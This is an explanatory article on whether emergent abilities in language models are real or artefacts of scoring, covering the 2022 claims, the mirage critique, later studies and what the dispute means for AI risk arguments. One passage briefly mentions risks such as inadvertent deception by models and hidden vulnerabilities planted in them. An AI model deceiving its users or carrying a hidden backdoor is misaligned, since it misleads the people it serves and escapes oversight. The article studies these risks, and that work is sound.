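# How the Debate over Emergent Abilities in Language Models Affected Beliefs about AI Risk

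## What is an emergent ability, and why did it worry people?

In AI research, an emergent ability is one that a large language model has and that smaller models of the same kind lack. The term usually also implies that the ability appears suddenly as models grow and that nobody could have predicted it by studying the smaller ones. Researchers, most of them at Google, gave the term this meaning in 2022. People who feared that AI could become dangerous took it up because harmful abilities might also appear suddenly and unpredictably. In April 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied that the apparent jumps come from the way researchers score the models. Their argument is called the mirage critique, after the title of their paper. By then journalists and politicians were also using the term, often with some confusion about what it meant, according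 to a 2024 explainer from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University.

### What researchers measure

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes large language models as deep neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start as random values. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts them so that the network gives a higher probability to whatever actually comes next in the text. Programmers write this procedure, but they don't type in facts the trained model will have learned, such as that apples grow on trees. The term "large language model" has since widened, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues,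 2026) also applies it to large models that handle images, computer code and commands to software tools.

Scaling up a model means giving it more parameters, more training text and more computing power, usually all together. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion. Researchers count the computing power used in training in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. The larger models of that period required around 10²³ of them.

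The basic measure of progress during training is the loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, and 2.30 if it was one in ten. The model's overall loss is the average over many tokens, and lower is better.

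Loss turned out to fall with surprising regularity. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and fitted simple curves to the results. For a model with N parameters and plenty of data, they found

loss ≈ (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

so that each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Put in GPT-2's size and the formula gives roughly 2.3. Extend it to GPT-3's size, far beyond anything in the original experiment, and it gives about 1.6. That is like moving from a typical probability of one in ten for the correct token to one in five. A fitted curve of this sort is a scaling law. The word "law" flatters it a little, since different experiments give different slopes, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats scaling laws as local empirical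 models and not as universal theorems.

A smooth curve against model size also doesn't guarantee a steady pace from year to year. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gave the company's loss figures for models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Their fit plots loss against date, not against size or computing power, so it does not by itself contradict a scaling law.

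Researchers can't tell much from a model's loss about what it can do for its user, so they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Each benchmark needs a metric, a rule that turns the model's answers into a score. The strictest common metric is exact match, which counts an answer only if every part of it is right. If the question is 417 + 385, a model that answers 812 instead of 802 gets a zero, the same score as a model whose answer isn't even a number. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a model that guesses at random scores about 25 percent, so researchers look for scores clearly above that.

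### Two senses of emergence

The term "emergence" was in use long before language models. In the study of complex systems, it means that the behavior of a whole is hard to work out from its parts. Ant colonies and markets are examples, since no single ant has a plan for the colony and no single buyer sets the market price. By contrast, an engineer can explain a car more or less part by part.

In this older sense, nearly everything a neural network does is emergent. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, gives the example of a network that has learned to recognize cats. Each artificial neuron performs simple arithmetic, but the ability to recognize a cat belongs to the network as a whole, not to any single neuron or layer. This kind of emergence doesn't have to be sudden, as Krakauer and colleagues illustrate with fluids. Physicists can describe water by its pressure and total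 mass without tracking each molecule, and that compact description is what makes the fluid's properties emergent. They would call a language model's abilities emergent only where researchers can show a comparable reorganization inside the network.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a long Stanford report on general-purpose models, brought the older sense of emergence into the discussion of large models. It called behavior emergent when it is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Its example was GPT-3's ability to perform a new task from a description or a few examples in its input, which its makers had neither trained for nor expected. The Stanford group already associated emergence with surprise and with anxiety about unanticipated consequences, but their definition did not mention speed. In a reply that October,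 *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, Steinhardt (2021) complained that the group had found the right theme but had not followed it to its conclusion. He added that emergence means such systems can change quickly.

A few months later, Steinhardt's *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022) used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in quantity, drawing on the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Steinhardt called the sharp cases "phase transitions". Uranium was one example, since it needs a certain mass before a chain reaction starts. Economic specialization was emergent but not sharp, because it develops more gradually. The distinction was useful, but it fell out of use before the end of the year.

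Much of the data came from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks for language models released in 2022 by 450 authors from 132 institutions. The contributors deliberately included problems they thought were beyond the models of the day. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that BIG-bench scored each task's response to scale for "linearity", meaning steady improvement, and "breakthroughness", meaning sudden improvement. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), whose author contributed to BIG-bench, summarizes the pattern: tasks that mostly needed knowledge or memory improved gradually, while breakthroughs clustered in tasks with several steps and in tasks with brittle metrics. The suspicion that scoring had something to do with the jumps therefore dates from the same time as the systematic evidence for them.

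### The claim of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) established the narrower sense of the term. It defined an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". Wei, Tay and colleagues adapted this definition from Steinhardt. The definition doesn't mention a sharp change, but they brought that idea back when they described the graphs, in which performance stays near random guessing until the model reaches a critical scale, then rises well above it. They called this a phase transition and held that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

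Suddenness and unpredictability are additions to the formal definition, as CSET noted, and they account for most of what makes emergence seem mysterious. Taken literally, the definition also covers skills that grow gradually, such as those that professional basketball players have developed since the age of five.

Arithmetic became the standard example. One of the paper's graphs plots accuracy against training compute for a BIG-bench test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's accuracy stays near zero while compute grows by several powers of ten, then starts to rise at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, with the 13-billion-parameter model. Google's LaMDA models follow the same pattern, but their accuracy doesn't start to rise until about 10²³ FLOPs and 68 billion parameters.

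Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, give the figures for three-digit addition alone:

| GPT-3 model size | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Under 6 billion parameters | Less than 1% |
| 13 billion | 8% |
| 175 billion | 80% |

The results in the table are striking, but the GPT-3 series had no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a more than thirteenfold gap. The table therefore cannot show whether accuracy jumped at some point in that range or rose gradually across it.

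An ability can jump while the loss declines smoothly because the loss is an average over many kinds of text. Three-digit addition is a very small part of that text, so performance on it can change quickly without noticeably changing the average. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than the average for a season.

Wei and colleagues gathered many more cases. The most telling may be Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when given one worked example. Its developers suspected the model's design or training objective, and suggested building a model that reads text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and the same one-directional design as GPT-3, and it beat chance. This is better evidence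 of unpredictability than the arithmetic graph, because the people who knew GPT-3 best had offered a diagnosis beforehand and it was wrong.

The scale at which an ability appears varies between models. On 14 BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3 performed near chance at 137 and 175 billion parameters, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model did better than chance, perhaps because Google had trained it on better data. Wei and colleagues therefore did not tie any ability to a fixed scale. They also warned that exact-match scoring may "disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", but thought this was at best an incomplete explanation because they saw jumps on multiple-choice tests too.

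### Why a jump would matter for safety

Suppose one version of a model cannot find and exploit serious software flaws, but the next version can. If the skill had been improving along a visible trend, the developer could restrict access to the model, and the software's maintainers could start repairing it. But if the skill appears suddenly, with no sign of it in tests of the earlier version, attackers may be using the model to exploit flaws before anyone has prepared.

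CSET used much the same example when it was still hypothetical. By July 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) was reporting that frontier models, then the most capable general-purpose models, were becoming too capable for the benchmarks built to measure their hacking.

The researchers who described the jumps also warned that they could be dangerous. Ganguli and colleagues showed abrupt gains in fairly harmless skills and cautioned that harmful ones might appear at scale in the same way and be hard to anticipate. Wei and colleagues included a subsection on "emergent risks", such as inadvertent deception and hidden vulnerabilities planted in a model, but added that the risks of language models deserve attention whether or not they fit the definition of emergence. Some of the worry never depended on abruptness. Ganguli and colleagues also pointed out that a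 finished model accepts any input, so its makers may not learn of an ability until somebody happens to ask for it. This would be true even if the ability had grown smoothly.

### Chronology, 2022 to 2026

- **11 January 2022.** Steinhardt publishes the blog post that separates emergence from phase transitions.
- **June 2022.** The BIG-bench team and Wei and colleagues release their papers. Ganguli and colleagues present theirs at a conference in Seoul.
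- **April 2023.** Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo release *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*
- **2024.** CSET publishes its explainer. By then, it reports, the House Science Committee has described the 2022 findings as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis", and the television program *60 Minutes* has told viewers that some AI systems teach themselves unexpected skills.
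- **2025.** Berti and colleagues survey the dispute and find it unsettled. Krakauer and colleagues argue that accuracy curves, smooth or abrupt, cannot settle it.
- **8 July 2026.** Constantin reports that models have outgrown the standard tests of hacking skill.
- **22 November 2026.** Pachocki publishes OpenAI's loss figures and proposes loss as a basis for shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham publish their analysis of the acceleration two days later.

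## How can the choice of metric make steady progress look like a jump?

The mirage critique starts from the same smooth loss curves that made the jumps look strange. If a model's predictions improve steadily as it grows, a sudden rise in its test score may come from the rule that turns predictions into scores. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory, compares this to an athlete training to clear a one-meter hurdle. The height the athlete can jump rises steadily with practice, but the chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly.

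### From falling loss to a sudden score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this idea into a short derivation. They suppose that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as its number of parameters N grows, for example as a power law of the kind that Kaplan and colleagues fitted:

loss = (N / c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative

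Because the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token, p follows directly:

p = e^(−loss)

As the loss falls smoothly toward zero, p rises smoothly toward one. Now suppose that a correct answer has L tokens and that the metric is exact match, so that all L have to be right. If the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then

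chance of an exact match ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, the formula gives these results:

| Chance p of getting each token right | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.74 |

For a ten-token answer, raising the per-token accuracy p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than 3 percentage points to the exact-match score. Going from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 32 points, and going from 0.9 to 0.97 adds 39. On a graph against model size, the score stays nearly flat and then rises steeply, even though the number of wrong tokens has been falling all along. The bend is sharper for longer answers and disappears for one-token answers, where the exact-match score equals p.

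A small test makes the flat part look even flatter. The model in the top row answers about one question in a thousand correctly. On a test of 100 questions, it will score zero about nine times in ten. With 1,000 questions, it will still score zero more than a third of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues call the smallest nonzero score possible on a test its resolution, which is one divided by the number of questions. They also say that false jumps can come from testing too few models in the range where the score climbs. If only one model falls in that range, the climb looks like a step.

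The derivation assumes that tokens are independent and equally hard, and neither is true. If a model always got either all ten tokens right or all ten wrong, exact match would equal p, and the metric would distort nothing. Dependence of this kind makes the curve bend less, by an amount that can't be calculated from p alone. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is false, and they describe one step in their appendix as an approximation that "would make most mathematicians cry". They defend the derivation on the grounds that its curves look like the published ones.

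They also have to assume that the loss on the answers to a particular task falls smoothly, because the scaling laws describe only the average loss over all kinds of text. Kaplan and colleagues' curve for that average is far too shallow to produce the table above. With their exponent of 0.076, cutting the loss from 0.69 to 0.03 would take roughly 10¹⁸ times as many parameters. So if models of realistic size go from the top row to the bottom one on some task, their loss on that task must fall much faster than their average loss. Only experiments can show whether it falls smoothly.

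The GPT-3 addition scores allow a rough check. If the answer to a three-digit sum is three tokens, one per digit, the scores of under 1, 8 and 80 percent correspond to values of p below 0.22, about 0.43 and about 0.93. p still improves a great deal, but the final rise looks much less like a leap, because p has already gained at least 0.2 by the 13-billion-parameter model.

Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because the answer is a single letter. The usual metric gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. A model that gives the correct option 24 percent and a wrong one 26 percent gets no credit, but it gets full credit if those figures are swapped. If the correct option becomes the most probable one on many questions at about the same model size, the score jumps. The Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts, changes gradually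 as the probabilities change. On a question with two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the correct one. When that probability rises from 0.40 to 0.49, the Brier score improves from 0.36 to 0.26, while the multiple-choice score stays at zero.

### What Schaeffer and colleagues tested

Wei and colleagues had already suggested in 2022 that the scoring might make steady progress look like a jump. They checked this on six BIG-bench tasks and found that loss fell among small models whose scores had not yet risen. They concluded that the scores can hide real gains, but that this did not explain the jumps or help anyone predict the model size at which one would occur. Schaeffer and colleagues, who credit the BIG-bench team with a similar discussion, turned the idea into testable predictions.

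"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used GPT-3 for its most direct test because the public could query it. Four sizes were available in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each model multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. The paper then scored the outputs in two ways. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. Under token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly. Because both metrics scored the same outputs, the difference between the two curves can only come from the metric.

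"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reported results on a larger set of test questions, where every model scored above chance under exact match. The small models could do some arithmetic, but the usual tests had too few questions to detect it. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as predicted by the formula p^L, where p is the chance of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens in the answer.

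This is a clean experiment, but it included only four models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next. Many smooth curves would fit four points, and a sudden change between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters would not show up in the results. The original evidence for the jumps had the same weakness, so neither side could determine the shape of the curve in that range.

Most of the other models were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-bench results to check which metrics the jumps occurred under. If an ability really does appear suddenly, the jump should appear under every reasonable metric. They found possible jumps under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In a set of cases that Jason Wei had labeled by hand, more than 92 percent occurred under two metrics, exact match and the multiple-choice score. That percentage is weaker evidence than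 it seems, because it partly depends on how widely BIG-bench uses those two metrics. In a more direct follow-up test, Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which the multiple-choice score of Google's LaMDA models jumped, rescored them with the Brier score, and found no jump.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns about chance results. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations (the paper gives the total as about a million). Anyone who searches that many graphs for a sudden rise will find a few produced by chance.

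In the last test, the researchers produced jumps on purpose. To their knowledge, nobody had reported abrupt new abilities in image models, so they trained several kinds and chose metrics that would make such abilities appear. One was an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. Its average error fell smoothly as the network grew, but when they counted only the pictures whose error fell below a fixed cutoff, the same networks seemed to gain the ability to reconstruct pictures suddenly. They got a similar result with handwritten digits and characters by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a group correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump on its own, but not that this happened in any particular language model.

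The paper was an immediate success. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, gave Schaeffer and colleagues an Outstanding Paper award in 2023.

### Which score matters in use?

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply on a personal website, Wei granted that a less strict metric can smooth some of the curves but denied that this makes emergence less important. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei argued that partial credit for it would be arbitrary and wouldn't help the person who asked.

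Berti and colleagues give an even better example, in which a model adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724. The edit distance is only one token, but the answer is off by 7,000. Edit distance measures how closely the text of an answer resembles the correct one, so a model can improve on it without becoming any more useful as a calculator.

This objection is correct that a jump in exact match may matter a great deal to users, and Schaeffer and colleagues concede some of it when they write that the best metric arguably depends on what people want. But it does not show that anything inside the model changed abruptly.

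Windows on Theory extends this argument by pointing out that much real work, especially work that involves reasoning, consists of many steps in a row, and one bad step can ruin the result. If the ten tokens in the table above were ten steps of such a task, the table would show a real change in what a model can finish. A model with a 0.7 chance of getting each step right would almost never complete the task, while a model with a 0.97 chance usually would. In this case, the all-or-nothing metric accurately measures whether the work got done.

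### Would the smooth metric have given any warning?

A more damaging objection is that researchers applied the smooth metrics only after seeing the jumps. Wei agreed that a smooth substitute would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict exact-match scores in advance, but had seen no substantial evidence that they could. Schaeffer and colleagues explained the shape of existing curves, but none of their tests used small models to predict the score of a larger, untested one. Researchers have since developed methods for making such predictions.

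It is easy to see what to measure in addition, because the answer divides into digits. For more complex tasks, a post on Windows on Theory points out, we may not know how to break the task into simpler, predictable parts until we have solved it. Its example comes from research on parity, the problem of telling whether the number of ones in certain positions of a string is odd or even. When a network learns parity, its error and loss both drop abruptly, but its weights on the relevant positions improve gradually. To track that progress, a researcher would have to know which positions are relevant, which is what the network is being trained to find.

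Parity is a toy problem, but it shows that steady progress doesn't always appear in the loss. There may be similar cases in language models. Wei's example is a BIG-bench task in which the model transcribes text from the International Phonetic Alphabet. The loss curve has a large kink, and several metrics that give partial credit rise sharply at the same model size.

Some other supposed counterexamples are weaker than the kink in the transcription task's loss. Berti and colleagues cite a jump in French-to-English translation under BLEU, a metric that compares short sequences of words in a translation with those in a reference version. Schaeffer and colleagues class BLEU as a sharp metric, although it gives partial credit and so looks smooth. In its standard form, it multiplies together the match rates for sequences of one, two, three and four words, so a zero in any of them makes the whole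 score zero. A three-word translation that matches the reference perfectly therefore gets zero, since it contains no four-word sequence. The two sides disagree about which metrics count as smooth, and this accounts for some of their disagreement about the evidence.

Wei also answered critics who attributed the jumps to how the graphs were drawn. Most of the graphs plot model size on a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step multiplies the size by the same factor. Wei replotted the GPT-3 arithmetic results on an ordinary scale, and the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there. Critics also argued that the curve would look smooth with enough models of intermediate size. Wei accepted that it might, but replied that a researcher with results only from the flat part would still have no way to predict the rise.

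Wei was more confident about tasks on which performance falls over several model sizes and then suddenly recovers, and doubted that any other metric would make those curves smooth. Another favorite example was chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It makes small models worse and large ones much better. But a reversal like that doesn't require a sudden change. If a model often gets individual steps wrong, more steps give it more chances to fail, and as its reliability steadily improves, the steps could eventually help more than they hurt.

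### Did the jumps "evaporate"?

Above their GPT-3 graphs, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that claimed emergent abilities "evaporate" under a different metric or with better statistics. Berti and colleagues dispute the word "evaporate", pointing out that some of the edit-distance curves are irregular and that the match between the mathematical model and the data was judged by eye, without error bounds or statistical tests. They also object to the switch to a logarithmic scale for accuracy in the graphs that show small models scoring above chance. On that scale, a rise from 10 to 100 percent takes up no more room than a rise from 1 to 10 percent. For the longer answers, accuracy still rises from below 10 percent to nearly 100 percent at the largest model, a large improvement.

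Both sides are right about the graph. The formula p^L predicts a steep rise in accuracy, so finding one does not contradict the critique. The critique removes the idea that the small models had no ability at all, and the need for a special event to explain the rise. The practical difference between the models remains, and "evaporate" should not be taken to mean that it vanished.

Berti and colleagues have a stronger case against the survey of BIG-bench metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the results with an "emergence score", which divides the total change in performance by the size of a typical step between one model and the next. According to Berti and colleagues, a result had to score above 100 to count as emergent. They imagine four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. The total change is 85 points and the typical step is 10, so the emergence score is only 8.5, even though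 most people would see a jump. A cutoff of 100 was bound to make jumps look rare. The criticism doesn't affect the 92 percent figure, which came from Wei's hand-labeled cases, not the score.

### A threshold in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted benchmark scores against loss instead of model size. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on twelve benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. The same pattern appeared in 28 smaller models that they trained from scratch on different amounts of text.

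On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in subjects from law to computer science; C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese; and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with smooth metrics to see whether the threshold would disappear. The probability that the model gave to the correct option stayed flat until the same point. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve earlier, but they argue that the early gains don't reflect knowledge of the answers. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25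 percent has a score of 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score by spreading its confidence evenly, without learning anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of knowledge, and the models did not reach such a score until their loss fell to the threshold.

They made the same argument against the LaMDA result. They estimated that only the largest LaMDA model scored above chance on the tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored, so the jump remained after the change of metric. This estimate is a conjecture, because they had to guess how the published scores had been adjusted for the number of answer options.

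The main experiment is still some of the best evidence against the idea that scoring alone explains the jumps, and it includes many more measurements than the four GPT-3 models could supply. But it shows a threshold rather than a leap, since scores climb gradually as the loss falls further below 2.2. The word problems were scored only by exact match, with no smooth metric. The figure of 2.2 applies to one mixture of text and one way of dividing it into tokens, so it can't serve as a warning threshold for other developers' models.

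It is also unclear what models learn at the threshold. MMLU uses multiple-choice questions to test subjects such as law and medicine, so a model has to know the subject and also give its answer in the required form. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) attribute the jumps on MMLU to the second requirement. If they are right, a sudden rise in scores may mostly show that the model has learned the multiple-choice format.

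### Luck in training

In a paper first released in 2025, Zhao and colleagues offer an explanation that fits neither side of the debate. Every model starts from random numbers, and developers normally train only one model at each size, so they don't see what would happen if they trained hundreds.

Zhao and colleagues taught very small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit ones. At each size, they trained 200 models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters. Some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, and others had not, with few in between. A graph that followed a single seed from one size to the next might show a sudden jump or a fairly steady rise, depending on the seed.

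The share of models that got more than 20 percent of the long sums right rose gradually with size, except for one abrupt step when the models went from two layers to three. Suppose that 30 percent of runs succeed at one size and 60 percent at the next. A laboratory that trains one model of each size has a 42 percent chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, and it would probably report an emergent ability.

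The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues rescored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which is a smooth metric, so exact match did not cause them. For a test closer to a real language model, they took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, randomly scrambled the last part of the network in 80 different ways, and retrained each version on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most of the versions with half a billion parameters scored near zero. At 10 percent they split into two clusters, one near zero and the other at the guessing level or above. Above 20 percent, all of them reached at least the guessing level. Versions with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level at only 10 percent. The loss on MMLU also formed clusters across versions, while the distribution of ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak.

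These results may also explain Wei's dips and recoveries. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because fewer runs succeeded, but the average among successful runs did not fall.

The findings are a problem for the mirage critique because they show two models of the same size, trained on the same data, that differ sharply under a smooth metric, which p^L cannot account for. They are also a problem for the original claim, because the size at which one model succeeds may be a poor guide to the smallest size that could. In the addition experiment, a few runs succeeded well before most did. However, all of this evidence comes from tiny or partly scrambled models. Training a frontier model 80 times would cost far too much, so nobody knows how much luck matters at that scale.

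### More evidence from 2025

Berti and colleagues describe two studies from 2025 whose results seem to conflict. Gu and colleagues trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies, then measured how well the models had learned the biographical facts. They found sharp transitions as they increased either model size or the share of biographies, and the transitions appeared in the loss itself. Sun and Wang analyzed leaderboard scores for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and for 4,569 models on six harder ones. They found no sharp transition on any of the twelve benchmarks. The curves were continuous, though often wavy, and on some benchmarks the scores declined at the largest sizes.

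The studies are compatible. Sun and Wang pooled models from many developers, with different designs and training data. If each family's performance jumped at a different model size, the average across families would still rise smoothly. Their result is good evidence against a universal size at which an ability appears, but Wei and colleagues had never claimed there was one. The result is much weaker evidence against jumps within a single family.

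Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for sudden changes during the training of one very small model, with 3.6 million parameters, that learned to write one character at a time from the works of Shakespeare. They tracked the average length of its words, how many were real words, and how varied its vocabulary was. Early in training, the output changed from fragments to recognizable words and several of these measures shifted together, while the loss curve showed nothing unusual. Hong and Hong take this as evidence of a real reorganization, but they had chosen measures that might reveal one, and the choice of metric can either hide a sudden change or create the appearance of one. Their study also examines change over the course of training, not across models of different sizes.

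### What the critique refutes

The critique shows that steady improvement can produce a sudden jump in exact match or in a multiple-choice score. Such a jump is therefore not enough to conclude that anything in the model changed suddenly, though that conclusion had seemed natural in 2022. The critique also refutes the claim that the smaller GPT-3 models could not do the arithmetic tasks at all. It makes long lists of emergent abilities much less impressive, since so many of the entries depend on the same two metrics.

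The critique is compatible with the claim that a larger model can do things in practice that its predecessor could not. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly is useless for most purposes, and the next one may answer three in four correctly. The critique implies we should expect such changes on tasks with many parts that must all be correct.

It also doesn't refute the claim that such changes are hard to foresee. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a smooth curve often exists, but a forecaster still has to find the right curve beforehand and know how it relates to success at the task.

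The critique also leaves open whether some abilities really do appear abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages" and allowed that others might be genuine, which is a more cautious position than their paper's title suggests. Finally, a change of metric can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test, because there are no answers to rescore.

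## Which arguments about AI risk needed sudden jumps?

People who saw emergent abilities as a reason to fear AI had different fears. Some thought a harmful skill might appear abruptly between one model and the next. Others thought nobody would know which skills to expect, tests would miss skills a model already had, or steady progress would reach a dangerous level within a few years. Only the first fear depends on sudden jumps, so the mirage critique affects these arguments very differently.

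### The argument from sudden jumps

1. Some abilities are missing from one model and strong in the next, and tests of the earlier model give no sign of them.
2. Harmful abilities can appear in the same way.
3. Developers, governments and possible victims need time to prepare between the first sign of a harmful ability and the point at which it becomes dangerous.
4. Therefore, a harmful ability could do serious damage before anyone has prepared for it.

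The evidence that abilities can appear without any sign came from graphs like the one for three-digit addition. Ganguli and colleagues gave two more examples. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent on the MMLU test, where guessing would score 25, but the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60. In a series of Google models that write computer programs, the share of programs that solved a given problem rose from 6 to 13 percent as the models doubled in size from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

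Schaeffer and colleagues took the argument seriously, and wrote that emergent abilities were a warning that larger models might one day master dangerous skills without notice. Their critique weakens the argument in two ways. First, addition problems, multiple-choice questions and computer programs all get all-or-nothing scores, so partial credit or a much longer test might have shown earlier progress. This is doubtful for MMLU, where Du and colleagues found a threshold even with smooth metrics. Second, if arithmetic seemed to jump only because of its scoring, it is no longer a precedent for a harmful skill that really does appear suddenly.

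The critique doesn't affect the need for time to prepare. How much time there is depends on whether anyone is watching the right measure.

### A regulator's warning time

Suppose a regulator tests every new frontier model for the ability to carry out a cyberattack that has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A new model comes out every six months and is more reliable at each step than the last one. The regulator lets each model try the attack 20 times, and considers a model dangerous if its true success rate is above one in five. As with exact match, the chance of completing the attack is the chance of completing one step, raised to the tenth power.

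| Month | Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing the attack | Most likely successes in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.0006% | 0 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 12 | 0.7 | 2.8% | 0 |
| 18 | 0.9 | 35% | 7 |

If the regulator counts only completed attacks, it will probably see three zeros and then seven successes. The month-12 model has a 44 percent chance of succeeding at least once, but one success in 20 is easy to dismiss as luck, and the regulator couldn't infer from it that the next model will succeed a third of the time. The regulator will most likely have no warning, and at best six months.

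Now suppose the regulator knew from the start to score each step separately. By month 6 it has two results, 0.3 and 0.5, and a straight line through them reaches 0.9 at month 18. That gives it twelve months of warning. If it waits for a third result before trusting the line, it still has six months.

In a third version of the story, nobody thinks of scoring the steps until after the month-18 model has come out. The regulator can then rescore its old records and will find the same straight line. This explains the jump and may help with the next attack, but it comes too late to warn of this one. Researchers were in the same position with arithmetic, where they found the steady improvement only by rescoring models after the jump had been reported.

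The numbers are invented, but real scores have followed a similar pattern. On a 20-question test of three-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 would have scored zero about one time in five.

A real regulator would have a harder job than the one in this example, who knows what the ten steps are and works in a case where reliability rises in a straight line. CSET cites an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, in which groups of researchers spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks, some with a language model's help and some without. The models didn't seem to help. CSET doubts that it would be easy to find a smooth measure to predict when a future model would help. Trials of this kind also took almost a year to develop and run after GPT-4's release. A test that slow would use up even the twelve months of warning in the example.

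### The argument from unforeseen abilities

The regulator at least knew which attack to test for. Another argument concerns abilities that nobody has thought of:

1. Developers can predict a larger model's loss, but not which specific abilities it will have.
2. Some of those abilities may be harmful.
3. Developers and regulators can't choose the right tests and precautions unless they know which abilities to expect.
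4. Therefore, a new model may have harmful abilities for which nobody has prepared.

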